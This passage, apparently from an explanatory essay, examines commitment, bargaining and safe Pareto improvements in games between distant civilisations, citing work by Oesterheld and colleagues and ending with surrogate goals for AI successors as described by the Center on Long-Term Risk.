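Peden offers two replies. For Aristotle, a rational person wants to be good and so would prefer not to gain at another's expense. If Paul and Thallo both know that they have such preferences, they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. For Kant, a rational person acts on a rule that everyone in the same situation could follow, which excludes ruling alone. Paul and Thallo could cooperate if they were rational in either of these stronger senses, but each would need reason to think that the other was.

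Peden also considers whether foreseeing one's own behaviour takes away one's freedom. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that self-knowledge makes people freer. If Paul's son Leto knows that he could never bring himself to carry out a certain plan, he can avoid commitments that depend on it. A civilisation that understood itself this well could avoid promises it would later break.

### Commitments that can give way

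Commitments are less dangerous if they can be conditional on one another. In chicken, B could bind itself to yield to any civilisation whose own rule would make it yield in return, and to insist against everyone else. If two civilisations had this rule and could read each other's, both would yield and get 3. B would not yield to a civilisation that had already bound itself to insist, but then both would get 0.

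B can reduce this danger without rewarding insistence. Suppose B yields with probability y when A insists. A then gets 4y on average by insisting and 3 by yielding, so A has no reason to insist as long as y is below 3/4. If B sets y at 0.7, A gets only 2.8 by insisting. If A has already committed to insisting by mistake, they will clash 30 per cent of the time instead of every time. B can publish these odds, but it must hide the result of the random draw and be bound to follow it, because yielding will always look better to B once A has insisted.

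Forgiving some defections at random works in a similar way. If B forgives a small enough share of defections, A can know that share and still not profit from defecting. But if A knew in advance which defections B would forgive, it would commit exactly those.

Civilisations could also make every commitment provisional for a time. Suppose A and B are 100 light years apart and each commitment becomes binding 100 years after it is announced. If A announces a commitment in year 0 and B announces an incompatible one in year 60, B will hear of A's in year 100 and have 60 years to withdraw its own. But A won't hear of B's commitment until year 160, when its own is already binding, so each still has a reason to announce first. A 200-year wait would let both hear in time to withdraw, but each might then hold out in the hope that the other would do so.

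### Safe Pareto improvements

Even if some clashes are unavoidable, civilisations can try to make them less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for "safe" Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off however the players would otherwise have behaved.

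In one thought experiment, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default both countries raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If neither had raised an army, they could both demand it without going to war, and each would get 1. The other payoffs would be the same.

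The countries can therefore tell their commissions not to raise armies, but to treat two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The commissions then face the game in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. But if both demand the desert, each country really gets 1 instead of −3. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching instructions, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed opponent.

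Suppose each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game. Each country would average 0.75 by default. War would occur one time in 16, so replacing its payoff of −3 with 1 adds 4/16 and raises each country's average to 1. The countries do not need to know these odds to benefit from the change.

In the star-system game, tossing a fair coin to decide who insists and who yields would give each civilisation 2.5 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players may refuse such a lottery if each expects the other to yield. Each would then expect 4 without it. Players may also claim to expect this when they don't, to get better terms. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it benefits both civilisations, whichever is right about who would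 yield.

Other researchers have looked for improvements that people would choose without having to agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate. Each program computes the result of both sides following their original plans. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. For example, two countries heading for war could instead hold a lottery for the disputed territory, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

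DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate, if players do not expect others to punish them for it. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the star-system game that payoff is 1, so two civilisations that had both committed to insist would get at least 1 each instead of 0. They might still get less than the 3 each they would get if both yielded.

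Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players pay each other, which makes safe improvements more common and larger in randomly generated games. If players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how they play, safe improvements exist in nearly every game that isn't pure conflict. Distant civilisations would need a way to make the payments and a third party willing to buy the contract.

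The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes another version called a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about something new and otherwise unimportant than about what the agent values. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor should threaten the new thing instead. If the successor makes the same concessions as before, the threatener loses nothing by switching, and carrying out the threat does less harm. The Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

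These methods can fail if the players count on them. A civilisation that would normally demand half might demand 60 per cent if it knew that a clash would be harmless. Its neighbour would then have reason to reject the improvement. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers requiring a player to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. But the other side then has to verify what the player would have done in a situation that never arose. The players may also disagree about which of several improvements to adopt, which is another bargaining problem.

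A rule can also make a useful change impossible by the time it is needed. The agenda gives the example of AI developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal, even one that would protect what the developers cared about. Civilisations 100 light years apart would need at least 200 years to propose an improvement and receive an answer. To be ready for a first contact, they would have to write rules that allow such improvements before they knew whom they would meet.
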